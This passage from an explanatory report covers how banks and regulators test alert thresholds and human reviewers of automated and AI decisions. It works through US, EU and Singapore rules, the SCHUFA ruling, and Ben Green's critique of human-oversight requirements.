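The weighted sample is slightly worse for estimating the total number of errors, though, with a typical sampling error of about 62, compared with 50 for a simple random sample of 200. This is because each of the 50 lower-scoring alerts represents 180 alerts, so a single error among them adds 180 to the estimate. The weighted sample could also miss the worst errors if faulty triage logic, like Community Federal's, gave them very low scores. A bank could use the weighted sample each month to find errors and a larger simple random sample, perhaps once a quarter, to estimate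 how many there are.

Software errors can be easier to trace than those of a tired analyst, because a fixed rule treats similar alerts the same way. If a bank finds that the software closed an alert because of a wrong customer type, it can search for every other alert closed for that reason. This search is less reliable with a language model, which may give different reasons for similar decisions.

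### The reviewer who approves nearly everything

When an analyst has to approve each closure, her approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully she works. Suppose two analysts each review 500 recommended closures, of which 10 are wrong, and each approves 490. One has read the files and rejected the 10 wrong closures. The other has barely looked and has rejected 10 at random, most likely all of them correct. Both have an approval rate of 98%, so a manager who saw only that rate could not tell which analyst had read the files.

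Planted cases, here old alerts with a wrong recommendation to close, can show whether an analyst checks recommendations carefully or hardly at all. Ten are enough for this, though too few to measure the analyst's exact error rate. An analyst who normally catches 80% of wrong recommendations has less than a 1% chance of catching fewer than five of the ten, and one who normally catches 10% has an even smaller chance of catching five or more.

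Good test cases need convincing recommendations, because an analyst can spot a clumsy one from its wording without opening the account. The agent's own mistakes, which the bank finds when it samples closed alerts, are a good source because they come with the kind of rationale the analyst sees every day. Review times can help explain why an analyst misses most of the planted cases. If she spends ten seconds on each, she probably isn't reading them, but if she spends twenty minutes, she may need better training or access to more of the evidence.

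## What the law requires of thresholds and of human reviewers

Some financial rules require firms to justify and test their thresholds, and others require them to involve a competent person in the decision. Most of the detail on thresholds is in US rules and guidance, and most of the detail on reviewers is in EU law. None of the rules discussed here expressly requires a firm to measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes, so a bank that plants old cases in its analysts' queues does so by choice.

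### New York's rule on thresholds

Part 504 of New York's banking regulations, in force since 2017, is unusually specific. It requires a monitoring system to have "threshold values and amounts designed to detect potential money laundering" (March 2024 text, reproduced by Justia). It covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters, but not national banks such as U.S. Bank and Bank of America.

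The institution must test the whole system before and after it goes live, including the incoming data, the logic of each rule and the alerts it produces. It must record the assumptions behind its thresholds and keep checking that they are still relevant. It must also fund the system and have qualified people to run it and decide on alerts. Such testing should catch gaps like the one at U.S. Bank, where some Western Union transfers never reached the software.

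Part 504 requires banks to test their thresholds but sets no standard for the results. If a bank finds that 30% of the cases just below its threshold deserve a report, it has still met the testing requirement. If it identifies a need for material improvement, it must document the problem and its planned remedy, and the state's financial regulator can inspect that document. Managers who call the 30% acceptable can claim that they have nothing to document, though they may find it hard to defend the threshold as designed to detect money laundering.

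The December 2015 draft of Part 504 would have forbidden institutions to alter their monitoring on the grounds that they lacked the resources to review the alerts. The final version dropped this ban, so it doesn't expressly prohibit the kind of cap that U.S. Bank used.

### Federal program rules

Federal law is vaguer. The Bank Secrecy Act requires internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, training and independent testing, as Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) explains. FinCEN's rules also require banks to monitor customers for suspicious activity, but they don't specify how much of it a bank must find. FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that the existing rules "do not provide standards for program effectiveness".

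The FFIEC's manual for examiners fills some of the gap. It says managers should document their thresholds, be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks, and test them periodically. It also says that someone independent should check that the system detects suspicious activity, and that the bank should assign enough staff for its risks and volume of transactions. The February 2026 revision of the chapter on suspicious activity only removed references to reputation risk, according to the change log (FFIEC, 2026).

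The manual is guidance for examiners, not law, and it says that no bank can detect everything. If a bank followed a sound process and decided not to file a report, examiners should not criticize the decision unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Legal 500 advises banks not to change thresholds solely to reduce workload without assessing the effect on detection. This is a lawyer's advice, but a bank that ignored it would struggle to give examiners the explanation they expect.

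Banks have less to record about the human decision. According to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), the law doesn't require a bank to record a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, and a short statement is usually enough if it does. This saves analysts time, but it also means a bank may be able to explain the threshold behind 10,000 alerts and have no record of why an analyst dismissed any one of them. Part 504 is stricter because it requires a procedure for documenting how staff investigate alerts and reach decisions.

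### The proposed replacement

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to rewrite its program rules, and the Federal Reserve followed in July with a matching proposal for the banks it supervises, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In September, *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (American Banker, 2026) was still advising banks on how to prepare for a final rule, so the existing rules remained in force then.

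FinCEN's proposed rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), separates designing a program from running it. If a bank had designed its program properly, regulators could take enforcement action under the program rule only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. The bank would have to direct more attention to riskier customers, and examiners would not second-guess its reasonable choices. The bank could therefore raise the alert threshold for low-risk accounts and move analysts elsewhere with less fear of criticism.

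The proposal would not excuse the conduct at U.S. Bank. FinCEN's examples of serious failure include ceasing to perform controls consistently because resources have become inadequate, consistently ignoring warnings, and using monitoring systems that miss material volumes of transactions. A bank might learn of these problems from independent tests, reports on backlogs or its own employees. The tester generally could not report to the compliance officer who runs the program, so a colleague's signature would probably not have counted as validation.

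It is less clear how FinCEN's proposal would treat a bank that never tests below its threshold. Examiners would ask whether the bank knew or should have known that a lack of resources was undermining its program. The proposal could therefore allow punishment for deliberate ignorance, but it is harder to prove that a bank should have known when no memo records a bad test result.

### New guidance on models, with large gaps

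SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on testing banks' models from 2011 until April 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance still recommends that banks validate models, compare their predictions with outcomes and assign clear responsibility for them, including models bought from vendors.

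The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves out many of the systems that produce or close alerts. Its definition of a "model" excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. U.S. Bank's queries would probably fall outside that definition, and Bank of America's points might too. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, so it seems to leave out agents like the one FIS sells to US banks. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Community Federal had less than $1 billion. It most clearly covers a statistical or machine-learned score at a large bank.

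The definition could leave a less careful bank with less guidance to follow. A bank that chose its cash limit from a statistical study of past alerts might have a model, while a bank whose managers simply agreed on the same limit would not.

Even a covered bank can depart from the guidance, since the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The systems the guidance excludes are still regulated, because the program rules apply to monitoring whatever technology the bank uses. The agencies also plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

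### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

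Few of the systems behind financial alerts come under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but the same entry exempts software that detects financial fraud. The list does not include scoring companies, monitoring for money laundering or limiting the size of a trading firm's orders. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only applies rules written by people. Article 14 would therefore apply when a loan officer sees a machine-learned score for a person applying for a mortgage, but not when an analyst reviews a card-fraud alert.

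These duties now start on December 2, 2027, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026.

It is unclear how much awareness of automation bias will help. When European Commission researchers warned professionals that a model could lead them to discriminate, the professionals followed it no less than they followed a fair one. The warning was about discrimination rather than over-reliance in general, so the study is an imperfect test of Article 14. Still, a record that a lender gave its staff an hour's training on automation bias would not show that anyone decided better afterward.

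The Act sets stricter requirements for the software than for the human reviewer. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Article 15 requires developers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. No article expressly requires a figure for the reviewer's accuracy.

### SCHUFA: a score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies to lenders, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

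In *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered what "solely" means. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely someone is to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score, and SCHUFA gave her only a general account, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend.

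The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have rights against the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not the same rights against the agency that calculated it.

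The judgment doesn't set the percentage of decisions that must follow a score before a lender is considered to draw strongly on it. A lender might have 10,000 applicants a month, 8,000 with a passing score and 2,000 with a failing one. If its staff follow the score in 97% of cases, they depart from it in 300, and those 300 could be divided between the two groups in very different ways.

| | Staff refuse 300 people who passed | Staff accept 300 people who failed |
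|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the score | 97% | 97% |
| Failing applicants refused | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) |
| Passing applicants accepted | 7,700 of 8,000 (96%) | 8,000 of 8,000 (100%) |

In the first column, every applicant with a failing score is refused, as almost always happened in the German case. In the second, about one in seven gets a loan. An applicant with a failing score would have a much stronger claim against the first lender, though both lenders report the same 97%.

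A court would also need to know why staff agreed with the score. They may have agreed because most applications are easy and anyone would decide them the same way. The lender could find out by hiding the score from staff in a random sample of cases. If their decisions still match the score 96% of the time, seeing it changes few decisions. If they match only 75% of the time, seeing the score changes the result in at least 22 of every 100 cases. The court would want these figures for failing applicants, since the easy approvals could hide the score's effect on them.

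The departures may not show human judgment. If all 300 accepted applicants were existing customers, and the lender's policy is to accept every existing customer, a second automatic rule has overridden the first. Staff also need time and authority. Ten loan officers each working 120 hours a month would have about seven minutes per application, and if each override needed a manager's signature, many officers might not bother. European data protection authorities have said that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer must be able to change the decision.

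If the lender calculates its own score instead of using an agency's, the dispute is over whether its refusals are solely automated. If the lender lost, its process could still be legal under one of the exceptions, but it would have to offer the safeguards that go with that exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make the contract exception easier to use.

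### Human intervention in anti-money-laundering and market rules

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024 applies from July 10, 2027. Article 76 lets a bank use automated decisions, including those made with AI. But it requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone who isn't a regular customer, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

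The article doesn't mention closing an alert. A bank could argue that software can close one without a human because doing so changes nothing for the customer. The argument is weaker if the closure also lowers the customer's risk rating, because the bank may then reduce its checks, or if the alert was the bank's only occasion to consider ending the relationship. Courts will have to settle this. Until they do, a cautious bank would at least involve a person in any closure that affects the customer's rating.

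The regulation is also relevant to thresholds, because a bank may outsource much of its compliance work but not the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A vendor could still recommend a monthly quota of alerts, as U.S. Bank's vendor did, but the bank would have to approve it and take responsibility for it.

Firms that arrange or execute trades in the EU must look for insider dealing and market manipulation. The detailed rules, Commission Delegated Regulation 2016/957, require systems that produce alerts for further analysis and "an appropriate level of human analysis" of suspicious orders and transactions. The regulation doesn't define "appropriate", so a firm whose analysts spend ten seconds on each alert might claim to comply. Firms must also review their arrangements at least once a year and keep records of why they did or didn't report a case. This record-keeping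 duty is stricter than the US position on money laundering.

### Singapore's guidance for financial AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial firms in November 2025 and discussed human oversight as one of the controls. According to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, the guidelines urge firms to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. MAS's framework for financial agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detailed guidance on how firms can authorize and record an agent's actions and escalate them to a person.

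This approach suits agents better than a rule that a person must approve everything. An agent that collects documents for an analyst can do little harm if it makes a mistake, while one that releases a large payment to a new recipient may cause an irreversible loss. But the firm decides which actions are risky enough to escalate, so the escalation limit is another threshold that somebody has to justify and test.

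### A measured result or a person's presence

The rules differ in what a firm has to show about its software and about its staff.

| Rule | What the firm must show about the threshold or model | What it must show about people |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Part 504 | Tests and documented assumptions, with no required result | Qualified staff for alerts |
| US examiners' manual (guidance) | Periodic tests and independent validation | Adequate staff |
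| US model guidance, 2026 (voluntary) | Validation and comparison with outcomes | Clear responsibilities |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Measured accuracy and tests against metrics set in advance | Competent, trained people with authority to override |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No specific test | A person who can change the decision, if the firm is to avoid or safeguard automated decisions |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | The bank's own approval of its detection criteria | Meaningful intervention in listed decisions |
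| EU market-abuse surveillance | Working alerts and a yearly review | An appropriate level of human analysis |
| Singapore's guidance | Controls in proportion to risk | Escalation of agents' actions to a person |

None of these laws sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum share of missed cases. That is partly sensible, because a bank can't measure its detection rate for money laundering, and a fixed minimum would push it to send its analysts too many alerts. The AI Act comes closest to requiring a measured result, but only for the software. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the event, but they set no similar limit on how long a person may take to understand it. At Citigroup, software alerts appeared within six seconds, but the monitoring staff never acted on them in time.

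The terms "meaningful" and "appropriate" require more than a person's presence, so a regulator could reject a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. But the regulator would need evidence of this, and no rule in the table requires the firm to collect it.

### Can people do what these laws ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human input be meaningful. Green argues that most such policies rest on a mistake, because people mostly can't provide the oversight required. They often can't tell whether an algorithm's advice is correct, and they follow wrong advice and override correct advice.

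His second objection is that oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. The problem also occurs in private firms. Citigroup described its $444 billion basket as an individual error, although the firm had no limit that would have stopped it.

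Much of the evidence from finance supports Green's first point, but in the chemical-plant and trade-credit experiments people did well when they could check an alarm or had information the model didn't use. Staff need information the software lacks, time to use it and a reason to care about the result. A firm can provide all three, or at least check whether it has.

Green's own proposal allows for this, since it would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight, before they adopt it. Wei You Pan, who works for the database company MongoDB, argues similarly in The Business Times that banks should look for evidence of where human review catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service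 agent. A vendor has an interest in fewer checkpoints, but a bank facing costs that high should still want to know what the oversight achieves.

A law could require firms to test reviewers on cases with known answers and to report how many wrong recommendations the reviewers caught. This would work best for card fraud and lending, where outcomes eventually become known. But firms that write their own tests would have a reason to choose easy cases. The regulator could write the cases and change them each year, though it would need staff who know what a convincing mistake looks like.
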